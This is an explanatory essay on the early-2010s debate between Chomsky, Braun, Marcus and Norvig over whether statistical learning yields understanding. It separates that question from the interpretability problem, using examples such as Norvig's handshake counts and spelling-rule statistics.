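# Prediction without explanation: the early 2010s critique of statistical learning and the interpretability problem

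## What does a statistical learner learn, and what does it leave unexplained?

Between about 2010 and 2013, several linguists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers criticised statistical learning, the method behind the spam filters, speech recognisers and translation services of the time. They argued that computer programs could learn from examples to give good answers without understanding anything, and that their skills would therefore not carry over to new situations. Although most of these critics accepted that the method worked, they objected that accurate predictions do not explain why language, vision or anything else is the way it is.

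A related complaint is that the engineers who build a large learned model often cannot say why it gave a particular output. Researchers call this the interpretability problem. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its outputs. The two complaints are easy to confuse because writers use words like "insight" and "understanding" for both. An example about handshakes from the computer scientist Peter Norvig shows the difference between them, but it requires some background on how such models learn.

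### Learning from examples

A statistical learner is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers, called parameters, to example data. *A Few Useful Things to Know About Machine Learning* (Domingos, 2012) describes a spam filter that receives each email as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for each dictionary word that occurs in the email and a zero for each that doesn't. The training examples are old emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". In a simple version, the parameters are weights, one for each word, and the program labels an email as spam if the weights of its words add up to more than some threshold. Training searches for weights that label as many examples correctly as possible, and the share of wrong labels is the prediction error.

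Low error on the training examples doesn't show that a program can handle new ones, since it could have stored the examples. With 100,000 words in the dictionary, Domingos's coding allows 2^100,000 different emails, so a new message will almost never match a stored one. Practitioners therefore hold back some labelled examples as test data and measure the error on those. Domingos describes a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) that is right on 100% of the training data but only 50% of the test data, when the same learner could have found one that is right on 75% of both. Such a classifier has overfitted, meaning that its parameters encode accidents of the training examples.

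Testing on held-out data rests on an assumption, namely that the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. The assumption is easiest to see in a guarantee that Domingos derives. Call a classifier bad if its true error rate is above some small number ε. The chance that one particular bad classifier gets n independent random training examples all right is less than (1 − ε)^n. If the learner chooses among |H| possible classifiers, the chance that any bad one passes is less than |H|(1 − ε)^n. To push that chance below δ, it is enough to have

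n ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. For 100 yes-or-no features, a common type of classifier, and ε and δ both at 1%, this comes to half a million examples, though Domingos adds that a small fraction of them suffices in practice. The whole argument refers to a single source. The error rate ε is the rate on further cases from wherever the n examples came from, and for cases from anywhere else the formula guarantees nothing.

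Even within one source, data alone cannot determine the answers for unseen cases. A million examples of a yes-or-no function of 100 binary variables leave the answers to 2^100 − 10^6 cases unknown, and without some assumption a learner can do no better on them than guessing at random. Learners succeed because they build in assumptions that usually hold, for instance that similar examples have similar labels. The extent to which these assumptions hold depends on the domain, which is the kind of situation the examples come from, such as newspaper text or the photographs in one collection.

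### The systems of 2011

An n-gram model predicts the next word of a text from the few words before it. In the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) train one on three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so after "I" the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 and "do" a probability of 1/3. Training consists of counting these occurrences, and the resulting fractions are the model's parameters.

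Norvig calculates in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, looking two words back, needs 10^15 probabilities. No text is long enough to supply them all, so engineers use smoothing, which gives unseen sequences a small probability instead of zero. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained models on up to 2 trillion tokens (roughly, words), and these models contained as many as 300 billion word sequences.

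An n-gram model depends heavily on its training text. Jurafsky and Martin trained some models on Shakespeare and others on 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, then generated random sentences from each. A Shakespeare model with a four-word window produced "It cannot be but so", which comes directly from *King John*. The Shakespeare and newspaper sentences shared hardly any phrases, although both were recognisably English. Jurafsky and Martin call statistical models "pretty useless as predictors" when training and test text differ that much.

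Support vector machines were a leading tool for sorting things into classes. An engineer first turns each item, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called features, which makes it a point in a space of many dimensions. The program then looks for a boundary between two classes of points. Many boundaries may separate the classes, and the support vector machine picks the one with the largest margin, which Noble's (2006) primer defines as the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The program labels a new photograph by the side of the boundary it falls on. Braun (2011), a researcher in the field, described the method as millions of low-level features in a clever linear combination, and compared the "mind" of such a method to a calculator, in the blog post *Machine Learning: Beyond Prediction Accuracy*.

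Neural networks became the dominant method after the 2012 ImageNet challenge. In this annual contest, programs assign photographs to 1,000 categories, and a program makes an error when the right label is not among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports that support vector machines won in 2010 with 28.2% error and in 2011 with 25.8%. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won with 16.4%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. The next year, the vast majority of entries used networks of the same type.

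The earlier winners had trained support vector machines on features that people had designed. The Toronto network, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from the raw colour values of the pixels. It had eight layers, each of which combined numbers from the layer before, and 60 million parameters, fitted to 1.2 million labelled images. Backpropagation calculates how the network's error depends on each parameter, and training then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce that error. The designers choose how the layers are arranged, but what the middle layers respond to is a result of training.

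Some researchers had criticized neural networks for this. In a prologue to a later reprint of their paper, Krizhevsky and his co-authors recall that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, on the grounds that it gave "no insight into how to design a vision system".

### Counting handshakes

Norvig wrote his essay in reply to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had disparaged statistical models of language at a symposium in 2011. His example concerns the United States Supreme Court, which has nine justices. When the court convenes, every justice present shakes hands with every other. How many handshakes does that make? One possible answer is a table:

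| Justices present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

Another is the formula n(n − 1)/2. Each of n justices shakes n − 1 hands, but n(n − 1) counts every handshake twice, so the total is half that, or 9 × 8/2 = 36 for the full court. Norvig adds a variant that avoids the double counting by ranking the justices by seniority and counting only each one's handshakes with more junior colleagues. For nine justices that is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 8, which is again 36.

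Norvig insists that the table and the two calculations are the same theory. They are the same function over the range from 0 to 9, so no observation of the court could favour one over another. Anyone who prefers the formula needs some other reason, and Norvig gives a good one: Congress might add a justice. The formula would then give 10 × 9/2 = 45, but the table has no column for 10.

A learner trained on the table would have to fill the gap by assumption. A program that returns the nearest stored case gives 36. One that repeats the last increase, from 28 to 36, gives 44, and one that fits a quadratic curve gives 45. All of them have zero error on the ten known cases. Any answer is compatible with the table, because we can add to the formula a multiple of n(n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − 9), which is zero for every n from 0 to 9 and 3,628,800 for n = 10. Domingos observes that two real learners can likewise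 draw very different boundaries between classes and still agree wherever training examples are plentiful, which is also where most test examples lie.

Transfer means using what one has learned in one domain or task to do well in another. A tenth justice is a mild case, since the rule stays the same and only the number grows. Norvig also mentions ice hockey, where each player shakes hands after the game with the players of the opposing team. For two teams of six, the formula for twelve people gives 66 handshakes, but the true number is 6 × 6 = 36, so the formula fails here too. Somebody who knows where the formula comes from can repair it by applying the same reasoning about pairs, starting from the 66 possible pairs and subtracting the 15 inside each team.

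This is the intuition behind the critics' forecast that programs without understanding would fail in new situations. But the program that fitted a quadratic got the tenth justice right, even though it contains nothing about hands or pairs. A program can answer a new case correctly because of a lucky assumption about the shape of a curve, so transfer alone does not prove understanding.

### Two missing explanations

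Here, explaining the world means saying why the phenomenon a model predicts is as it is, while explaining the model means saying why it gave a particular output. The handshake table doesn't help explain why nine people make 36 handshakes, but its output is easy to explain, since 36 is the number in the last column.

Small word-sequence models are in the same position. Jurafsky and Martin give figures from an old system that answered questions about restaurants in Berkeley, California. After "want", the word "Chinese" has a probability of 0.0065 and "English" 0.0011. Anyone can trace these numbers back to counts of what users typed or said. Explaining why people in Berkeley wanted Chinese food more often than English food would require information about Berkeley that the counts don't contain.

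Conversely, someone can understand an answer without understanding the model that produces it. Suppose someone trains a large neural network to count handshakes. Its owner may know why ten people make 45 handshakes but not how millions of parameters combine to produce the number 45. The network is then a black box to its owner, who can observe its inputs and outputs but doesn't understand how it works.

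The two gaps also cause different problems. Domingos retells a story from data mining in which a supermarket finds that customers often buy beer and diapers together. The pattern is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether putting the beer next to the diapers would raise sales. The shop has to run the experiment to find out. An opaque model, by contrast, is hard to check and repair. Domingos warns that more sophisticated learners are harder to use partly because their internals are more opaque, and he thinks the insight people gain from a learner often matters more than its accuracy.

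The arguments of 2011 often combined two complaints about statistical models. One item in Norvig's list of what he takes Chomsky to be saying is "Statistical models are incomprehensible; they provide no insight." The first complaint is that people can't understand the model, and the second, on the most natural reading, is that the model doesn't help them understand language. Either could be true of a model without the other.

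The worry about opaque models is much older than this dispute. Turing (1950), the paper that proposed the imitation game, also suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Turing wrote that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he thought one wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, cites the remark early on as a statement of the challenge of interpretability. The remark does describe that challenge, but Turing did not present it as a problem. He used the teacher's ignorance to argue against the view that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

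The critique of the early 2010s combines several claims that need different evidence. One is the conceptual claim that prediction, however accurate, falls short of understanding. Another is a forecast that skills learned from one body of examples would fail in other domains, which experiments can check. The critics also attributed the expected failures to a lack of understanding, and this cause is harder to establish than the failures themselves. A further, historical claim is that the critics' complaint about unexplained phenomena led to the later research on unexplained models. A shared vocabulary is weak evidence for that influence, and citations or statements by the later researchers about what prompted their work would be better. Models now carry skills across many domains, which raises the question of whether anyone can explain them better than the models of 2011.

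## What did the critics of 2011 to 2013 say was missing?

The critics wanted different things. Mikio Braun, a machine-learning researcher, wanted programs that understand their data. Noam Chomsky wanted a science of language and thought that statistical modelling was leading people away from one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, wanted to know what it would take to build an intelligent machine, and doubted that neural networks alone would be enough. All three accepted that statistical learning worked, and Chomsky even based his main argument on the supposition that statistical models predict better than scientists do.

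### Understanding as preparation for new tasks

Braun, who had become disillusioned with his field, compared the support vector machine to a calculator in *Machine Learning* in January 2011. When people learn to predict something, he argued, they also begin to take the data apart and see how the parts are related. This lets them reason about the parts, and it "prepares us to transfer our knowledge to new tasks". The support vector machine does none of this, so Braun concluded that it has no understanding of its data.

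Braun's premises don't establish that such a program will cope badly with new tasks. He implied that it would but offered no experiment. Understanding may prepare a learner for new tasks, but something else might too, as a lucky assumption about the shape of a curve did for the tenth justice. The premise about people is also shaky because it rests on introspection, which Braun acknowledged was risky.

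He thought more elaborate methods had the same defect. He was unsure whether neural networks form meaningful internal representations. Graphical models, in which a designer specifies which quantities depend directly on which others, do extract structure from data, but only the kind of structure the designer has already put in.

Braun reported that colleagues usually gave one of two replies. Some asked why understanding would improve prediction accuracy. He agreed that accuracy is what many applications need, but he considered it a very reduced picture of human intelligence. Others argued that a learning machine need not resemble a mind, since aeroplanes fly well with stiff wings and engines. Braun answered that aeroplanes and birds obey the same principles of aerodynamics, whereas support vector machines and minds work on entirely different principles.

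That answer depends on whether learning has general principles that apply to both people and programs, as aerodynamics applies to both birds and aircraft. A defender of statistical learning could say that it does, because people and programs both have to generalise from a limited number of examples, and both need assumptions that go beyond them. Braun said his impression was that it does not, but he did not argue for this.

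His friends then suggested that if programs can do well on the usual benchmarks without understanding anything, researchers should look for tasks that require understanding. Braun proposed machine translation and object recognition. He cited the PASCAL challenge, a contest in finding objects in photographs, where programs scored 88% for aeroplanes, 57% for dining tables and only 44% for bottles. The score is average precision, which is highest when a program ranks every photograph containing the object above all the others. Braun's explanation was that a program can't learn every possible appearance of a dining table from low-level features, and would need a better understanding of the world the photographs show.

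The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit more ordinary ones. Bottles are often small and transparent, while aeroplanes often appear against an open sky, so a program that understood neither could still score higher on aeroplanes. The scores also don't measure transfer, since they compare categories within a single contest. If a later program did well on bottles, it might have gained some understanding, or the task might never have required any. Braun had no way to tell which, and admitted that he didn't know what a truly intelligent algorithm would be. In the same years, the computer scientist Hector Levesque worked on tests meant to make this distinction.

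### Prediction as a measure of success

In May 2011 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a symposium on minds and machines for its 150th anniversary. Tomaso Poggio, one of the organisers, opened it by naming recent successes such as Google search and Watson, the program that had beaten people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He said that each performed at human level in a narrow domain and that none was intelligent. It was therefore a respectable view that the new systems were narrow. Chomsky raised a different objection at the end of the session, when the psychologist Steven Pinker asked him about the field's turn towards learning from enormous amounts of data.

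According to the transcript of MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, Chomsky replied that much of this work succeeded only in an odd sense of the word, which counted "approximating unanalyzed data" as success. He knew of nothing like that in the history of science. Scientists who study bee communication, he said, run complicated experiments, such as having bees fly to an island to see whether they leave a scent trail. Someone could instead film many swarming bees and analyse the tapes statistically. Chomsky granted that this would predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can, and that more tapes would improve the prediction further. But he said the scientists wouldn't care, because they aren't trying to do that. Physicists could likewise analyse tapes of whatever happens outside an office window instead of studying balls that roll down frictionless planes.

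The following spring, Katz asked Chomsky to expand on this for *The Atlantic* in *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012). Chomsky now imagined somebody abolishing the physics department and feeding the tapes to the biggest available computer. He also imagined a weather forecaster who starts by assuming that tomorrow's weather here will resemble yesterday's in Cleveland, adds a few more such assumptions and corrects them after each result. The forecasts might become quite good, but meteorologists want to understand how the weather works. In the same way, he said, better statistics can give an ever closer approximation to the archives of the *Wall Street Journal*, "but you learn nothing about the language."

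Chomsky's argument has two premises: science aims at principles that explain why things happen, and a program can approximate a body of data more and more closely without anyone finding such principles. He concludes that a closer approximation is not in itself scientific progress. In his reply, Norvig disputes the sharp line between predicting and understanding that both premises assume. Chomsky does not predict here that the programs will fail. He could accept any test score and keep his argument, and he was willing to call the results effective engineering.

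A puzzle that Chomsky presented at the symposium illustrates what he wanted instead. In "Can eagles that fly swim?", "can" belongs with "swim", although "fly" is closer to it. A rule that picked the nearest verb would be much easier to compute, but according to Chomsky, all languages go by closeness in the structure of the sentence. He proposed that the brain builds sentences using only hierarchy, and that word order comes in only when people have to pronounce them. As evidence he mentioned researchers in Milan who studied people's reactions to invented languages. When a language formed the negative by putting a word in third position, the brain's language areas did not respond normally. He told Katz that one would want more evidence.

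An n-gram model trained on enough English would give "Are eagles that flying swim?" a very low probability because people don't say it. Chomsky wanted to know why they don't, even though the thought is sensible and a clumsier sentence can express it.

He also warned that careful measurement can mislead people who don't know what to look for. In an experiment of about 1640, somebody dried and weighed a pile of earth, planted a willow branch in it and added only water. After the branch had grown into a tree, the experimenter dried the earth again and found that its weight hadn't changed, which seemed to prove that water can turn into wood. The measurements were fine, but nobody yet knew about photosynthesis or that the air was supplying part of the material.

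The linguist Mark Liberman, who had taken Chomsky's courses as a student, objected in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* that the bee example combines an argument about the goals of science, which puts explanation above prediction, with one about methods, which favours contrived experiments over large records of what happens naturally. Liberman agreed that explanation is the key motive of science, but he thought the history of bee research was against Chomsky on methods. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, took up the subject because a colleague had concluded from laboratory experiments that bees were colour-blind, which anyone who had watched them among flowers would have found hard to believe. His student Martin Lindauer recorded the 25-day life of a single bee, task by task. Later researchers glued radar transponders to bees to follow their flights. Liberman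 thought the field's trouble in the mid-twentieth century was too little data of this sort.

Liberman's history shows that bee research is a poor argument against collecting massive data. It weakens the claim about goals less, because von Frisch and Lindauer gathered their observations to answer questions about how bees navigate and divide their work, while the tapes in Chomsky's example are not collected to answer any such question.

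### Statistics combined with structure

Chomsky told Katz that there was "nothing wrong with probability theory", though people often remember him as an opponent of statistics. At the symposium he said that the successes he knew of combined statistical analysis with some basic property of language. His example was how children pick out words from continuous speech.

One method of finding word boundaries uses transitional probabilities, the chances of each possible next sound given the sounds so far. After "eleph" an English speaker knows what is coming, but after "elephant" almost anything might follow. The next sound should therefore become hard to predict wherever a word ends. Chomsky wrote this in 1955 and assumed it was correct, but in MIT's transcript he says it turned out to be false. Charles Yang, a former MIT student, showed that in English the method mostly finds syllables.

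Yang got much better results by adding the constraint that each word has one prosodic peak, a point where stress or pitch is strongest. Under this constraint, two peaks must belong to two different words, so there has to be a boundary between them, and the statistics are needed only to locate it. Chomsky mentioned newer work that also used the pitch and stress patterns of whole phrases and did better again.

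This example shows that his position is narrower than the videotapes suggest. He objected to statistical analysis that ignores the structure of language, and here a method that had failed worked once it included a single fact about that structure. The example is consistent with Domingos's point that learners succeed because of their built-in assumptions. It doesn't show that people have to supply the assumption, since a program could conceivably discover the one-peak rule from recordings.

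Braun and Chomsky disagreed about whether designers should build structure into their models. Braun saw the need to do so as a weakness of graphical models, because he hoped for methods that would come to understand their data on their own. Chomsky thought that building in a known property of language was necessary for any progress.

Katz suggested a compromise, in which probability theory would connect noisy data with rich mental structures, wherever those structures come from. Chomsky answered that an infant picks language out of the noise at once, while an ape hearing the same noise does not, though it can do roughly the same probabilistic analysis. He concluded that the infant is looking for particular things and isn't using statistical analysis. The comparison with apes supports only the first claim. If apes can do the statistics but don't acquire language, statistics are not enough,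 but infants could still be combining them with something else, much as Yang's method does.

### Causes, abstract ideas and logic

In November 2012, deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, reached the front page of the *New York Times*. A network of this kind had won the ImageNet contest earlier that year. Within days, *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012) responded in the *New Yorker* that deep learning was important work but only part of what an intelligent machine would need.

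Marcus later reprinted the central passage in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018). In it, he assumed that an intelligent machine must represent causes, such as the relation between a disease and its symptoms, grasp abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to", draw logical inferences, and know what objects are and what people use them for. He wrote that deep learning had no means of representing causes and "no obvious ways" of performing logical inferences, and that it would probably have difficulty with abstract ideas. He concluded that it could serve as one component among several, as similar techniques did in Watson, which combined them with deductive reasoning and Bayesian inference, a method for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

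Much of this is hedged. A method with no obvious way of doing something may still have a way that training could find without anyone designing it. Marcus doubted this because of experiments he had run on small neural networks in 1997, which are also why his list includes an idea as simple as "identical to".

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, describes experiments in which he trained networks to output whatever number they received, so that 12 gives 12. The numbers were given as binary digits, and all the training examples were even. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 (1110) for 15 (1111). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the last output unit to switch on. Copying every digit fits the examples perfectly, but so does copying all the digits except the last and writing 0 there. People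 choose the first rule without noticing that there is another, whereas the networks behaved as if they had learned the second. Adding units or layers did not change this.

Marcus explained the difference using variables, placeholders like the *x* in algebra. Someone who has the rule "the output is *x*, whatever *x* is" can apply it to any number. Ordinary computer programs have such rules because programmers write them in. In a 2001 book, Marcus had argued that human minds need them too. His networks had no such rules and could only fill in gaps among examples like those they had seen.

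As with the handshake table, the known cases don't determine the answers for new ones. But Marcus was asking what a learner needs besides its evidence to generalise as people do. A more serious limit is that the networks had at most three layers, so their failure doesn't show what larger ones might learn. Marcus himself described a partial exception. Networks for images usually apply the same small detector at every position, a technique called convolution. This builds in one kind of "identical to", which lets the networks recognise an object after it has moved.

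### What Marcus has said since

By 2018 Marcus had ten separate concerns. One, in *Deep Learning*, was limited transfer, and his example was a program that played Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The program failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. He also repeated his complaint about causes, writing that a network can easily learn that taller children know more words but has more trouble representing the reason, which is that children grow while they learn.

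The fifth concern was opacity. A programmer normally gives a quantity a readable name, such as "last_character_typed", but the developers of a neural network can identify a unit only by its position in a layer. Marcus thought this could matter a great deal for debugging and for uses like medical diagnosis. He was less sure about the long run, and said that a sufficiently robust and self-contained system might not need to be transparent. The 2012 passage does not mention opacity. When he added it, he cited 2016 and 2017 work by other researchers, which suggests that he took the topic from them.

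He still saw deep learning as one tool among many, good for classifying images and sounds, and thought engineers should use it alongside programs that manipulate symbols. In 2025 he pressed the point against large language models, the neural networks behind modern chatbots. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he complained that they could not solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with eight discs. He hoped for machines that would combine the causal reasoning of the best scientists with the speed of computers. He told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

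Marcus's tone changed in September 2026, when OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize, which tests systems on unfamiliar environments, reported that Astra had surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels in its ARC-AGI-3 test. While playing, Astra wrote compact symbolic notes on the state of each environment and on what the controls did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive and found the notes "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had argued for symbolic models of this kind for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust the ability was. As a scientist, he was also disappointed that so little was known about how the system works.

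The notes support Marcus's view that a capable system would end up using symbols. Whether they also support his claim that deep learning needed other techniques beside it depends on where the symbols came from. He was right on both counts if OpenAI's engineers added separate machinery for handling symbols. If a neural network came to use them through training alone, he was right about symbols but too pessimistic about deep learning. Nobody can tell which happened without knowing how Astra works, and Marcus himself regretted not knowing that.

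In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing", but he stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and denied that artificial general intelligence had arrived. He added that the proof is 250,000 pages long and that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from it about how to do mathematics. This last point is closer to Chomsky's complaint of 2011 than to Marcus's own of 2012.

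### How the complaints differ

Chomsky's complaint is about scientific explanation. A program can predict what speakers will say without explaining why languages are as they are, and no gain in accuracy would satisfy him. Braun partly shared this complaint when he called the focus on accuracy a poor view of the mind. Marcus wanted the program itself to represent causal relations, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, so that it could reason about patients. This differs from Chomsky's demand for an explanation, since doctors may already understand the disease.

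Braun and Marcus were concerned with transfer. Chomsky did connect understanding with new situations when he told Katz how the training of engineers at MIT had changed. In the 1950s, he recalled, they learned how to build circuits and picked up useful tricks from the mathematicians. By the 1960s they were studying basic science, partly because technologies had begun to change so fast that only the fundamentals would still apply to later ones. But he was talking about what people need to know, and he did not use the argument to make predictions about programs.

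Hardly anyone in this group complained that people could not explain the models. Braun came closest in *Machine Learning*, where he mentioned his own research on how representations change inside a neural network. He wanted to find out whether the network understood anything, which is a different question from why it gave a certain output. Katz wrote in his introduction of opening a "black box", by which he meant the human mind. Chomsky observed that biologists had the complete wiring diagram of a tiny worm and still could not predict what it would do. A trained network presents a similar difficulty, but Chomsky was talking about neuroscience.

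None of these complaints implies another. The imaginary tapes of bees make excellent predictions but explain nothing, so a model can lack scientific insight and still predict well. The handshake formula explains the justices' total but gives the wrong number for hockey teams, so a model can contain a good explanation and fail in a new domain. Marcus's small networks failed on odd numbers for a reason that can be stated in one sentence, so a model can transfer poorly without being opaque. By Marcus's account, Astra did well in new environments even though he and others knew little about how it worked.

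## Is accurate prediction already a kind of understanding?

Norvig replied to Chomsky within a month of the symposium, in an essay that summarized Chomsky's position as five claims and answered each. He thought that science had always combined describing facts with explaining them, and that Chomsky gave too much weight to explanation. The essay was online by 31 May 2011, when Liberman recommended it in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* and judged its account of Chomsky's views mostly accurate.

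### Norvig's five answers

Norvig reads Chomsky as saying that the engineering success of statistical models is irrelevant to science. He answers that science and engineering develop together, so engineering success is evidence, though not proof, that a model is scientifically good. As examples of this success, he reports in a copy of *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* printed in January 2019 that all major search engines and speech recognisers were trained, probabilistic systems. Among 4,000 language pairs, Japanese and English was the only one he knew of for which a statistical program was not by far the best translator.

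Norvig now writes that engineering success is not the "sole" goal or the measure of science. The word "sole" is missing from the 2019 copy of his essay and from the passage that the blogger Bobev (2012) quoted, so the earlier version conceded more to Chomsky.

What the programs' success shows depends on how they achieve it. The computational linguist Martin Kay offered an explanation in a 2005 speech, partly reproduced on Language Log. Grammar leaves many sentences ambiguous, and choosing the right reading takes knowledge of the world, such as what a speaker might plausibly want. Kay thought that statistics about neighbouring words substituted for this knowledge, and he called them an "ignorance model". On his account, a good translation program shows that neighbouring words carry a lot of information about the world, but not how people use that information.

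Norvig also rejects the charge that modelling linguistic facts accurately is mere butterfly collecting. To see what scientists do, he went through the titles and abstracts in an issue of *Science* and an issue of *Cell*, as well as the 2010 Nobel Prizes. He concluded that every item was more about modelling the world accurately than about providing insight. One abstract described a chlorine-treated electrode for light-emitting devices. Norvig admits that he may be a biased judge. A bigger problem is that Chomsky had complained about approximating *unanalysed* data. People who design an electrode to match the energy levels of a material are applying a theory of how the device works. Such papers are more like the contrived experiments that Chomsky praised than like his example of videotaping bees.

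Responding to the complaint that statistical models are incomprehensible, Norvig concedes that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them one at a time. But people can study where a model succeeds and fails, and how well it learns from more data. This sometimes teaches them about language as well as the model, as it did when transitional probabilities failed to find English words.

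The next claim is that statistical models work in completely the wrong way, since people don't choose words by consulting a table of probabilities. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "I never" requires "fiddle" and "She never" requires "fiddles", however many times a speaker repeats "ever" before the verb. A model that predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words can't use the subject once it falls outside that range. Norvig accepts this as a criticism of such models, but not of probabilistic models in general. A probabilistic context-free grammar, for example, attaches probabilities to the branches of a sentence's tree structure and has no such limit.

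He adds that listeners need probabilities to work out what a speaker most likely meant from a noisy signal. Grammar also seems to come in degrees. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb that takes no object, yet somebody wrote "It quaked her bowels". A theory that sorts all sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical must either class this one as an error or change its rules and let in many bad sentences, while a probabilistic model can treat the use as rare. A defender of Chomsky could reply that how often people say something and whether their grammar permits it are separate questions.

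Finally, Norvig disputes the argument that statistical models provably cannot learn language, so language must be innate. The argument relies on a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold, which Norvig explains as a guessing game. One player picks a language from an infinite list and reads out sentences from it. The other must say which new sentences belong to the language. If context-free grammars generate the languages, no strategy guarantees a perfect score. Norvig replies that children don't face this task, and that J. J. Horning showed in 1969 that learners can identify *probabilistic* context-free grammars to within any small error. This removes one argument for an innate grammar, but it doesn't show that children learn statistically. In the 2019 copy Norvig thought it "much more likely" that they do. He now writes only that the innate ability could work statistically.

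Norvig is also suspicious of "why" questions. He compares Chomsky to Bill O'Reilly, a television presenter who said nobody can explain the tides. Critics pointed out that the gravity of the sun and moon explains them. Norvig imagines O'Reilly then asking why gravity works as it does, and says that only myth, religion or philosophy can address such questions. But gravity still explains the tides, even if we can't explain gravity itself. Chomsky's question about "Can eagles that fly swim?" is like the question about tides, and experiments can test his answer.

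### A spelling rule that predicts badly

Norvig's spelling example makes a better case for accuracy. Children learn the rule "I before E except after C". Norvig tested it on a trillion words of English text by calculating the probability that a word contains each combination of letters:

| | IE | EI |
|---|---|---|
| After C | 0.0014 | 0.0005 |
| Not after C | 0.0163 | 0.0041 |
| Total | 0.0177 | 0.0046 |

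Norvig's table mistakenly gives 0.163 for IE not after C. His calculation uses 0.0163, the only figure that fits the total.

"I before E", with no exception, is right 0.0177/(0.0177 + 0.0046) = 79.3% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers its accuracy to (0.0163 + 0.0005)/0.0223 = 75.3%. The exception changes the prediction only for words with a C before the two letters, and in those words CIE is almost three times as common as CEI, thanks to words like "science", "society" and "ancient".

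Counting showed that the rule "i before e except after c" is wrong, even though it can feel like insight. But the counts don't explain English spelling either. Some teachers apply the rule only where the letters sound like "ee", which removes the exceptions "science", "society" and "ancient", but not "species". That restriction depends on pronunciation, which letter counts don't include. Norvig agrees that insight would require a model that represents sounds, syllables and the languages that words come from.

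Norvig adds that a model with probabilities for all four-letter sequences could be ten times more accurate, presumably meaning that it would make a tenth of the errors. In the 2019 copy of *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he writes that such a model "offers little insight into what is going on". In the current version, he writes that it "does not offer concise insight", which suggests that the model's only defect is its length. But the handshake formula had another advantage over the table besides brevity, since somebody who knew where it came from could adapt it to hockey teams.

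Norvig also gives an example of a statistical model that provides insight. The ideal gas law, P = NkT/V, gives the pressure of a gas from the number of molecules N, the temperature T, the volume V and a constant k. It ignores what individual molecules do and is not exactly true, but it predicts well, and people learn more from it than they would from tracking every molecule. But much of the insight comes from deriving the law from the average behaviour of molecules. An engineer who had fitted the same equation to pressure readings would make equally good predictions without knowing why the equation holds.

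### Colorless green ideas

In 1957 Chomsky wrote that English speakers had never encountered the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", the same words in reverse order, or any part of either. They still recognise that the sentence is grammatical and the reversed version isn't. A model that relies only on word sequences that have already occurred would seem unable to tell them apart.

Norvig answers that every pair of neighbouring words had occurred. For example, the magazine *Current Opinion* printed "Ideas sleep in books" in 1912. A model that predicts each word from the previous one would multiply the probability of "green" after "colorless" by that of "ideas" after "green", and so on to the end of the sentence. Smoothing keeps the product above zero even if some pairs are missing from the training data, and the word order with more common pairs gets a higher probability.

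Norvig trained a simple model on books published between 1800 and 1954, so that Chomsky's sentence would not be in the training text. The model rated the grammatical order about 10,000 times more probable than the reverse. Fernando Pereira, a computer scientist, had earlier obtained a ratio of 200,000 with a model that also sorted words into categories. Categories help because a model trained on text with many adjectives before nouns can assign a relatively high probability to "green ideas" even if that pair never appeared in the text.

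This refutes the claim that a statistical model must treat the two sentences alike, although Norvig tested only one pair. The result doesn't show that probability measures grammaticality. Norvig points out that both versions are extremely improbable compared with "Effective green products sell well", and he counts this as an advantage over Chomsky's theory, which only classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It helps in guessing what somebody said but is a problem in judging grammar, because a low probability can mean either bad grammar or an odd thought. The ratio also doesn't explain why English puts adjectives before nouns.

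### Breiman's two cultures

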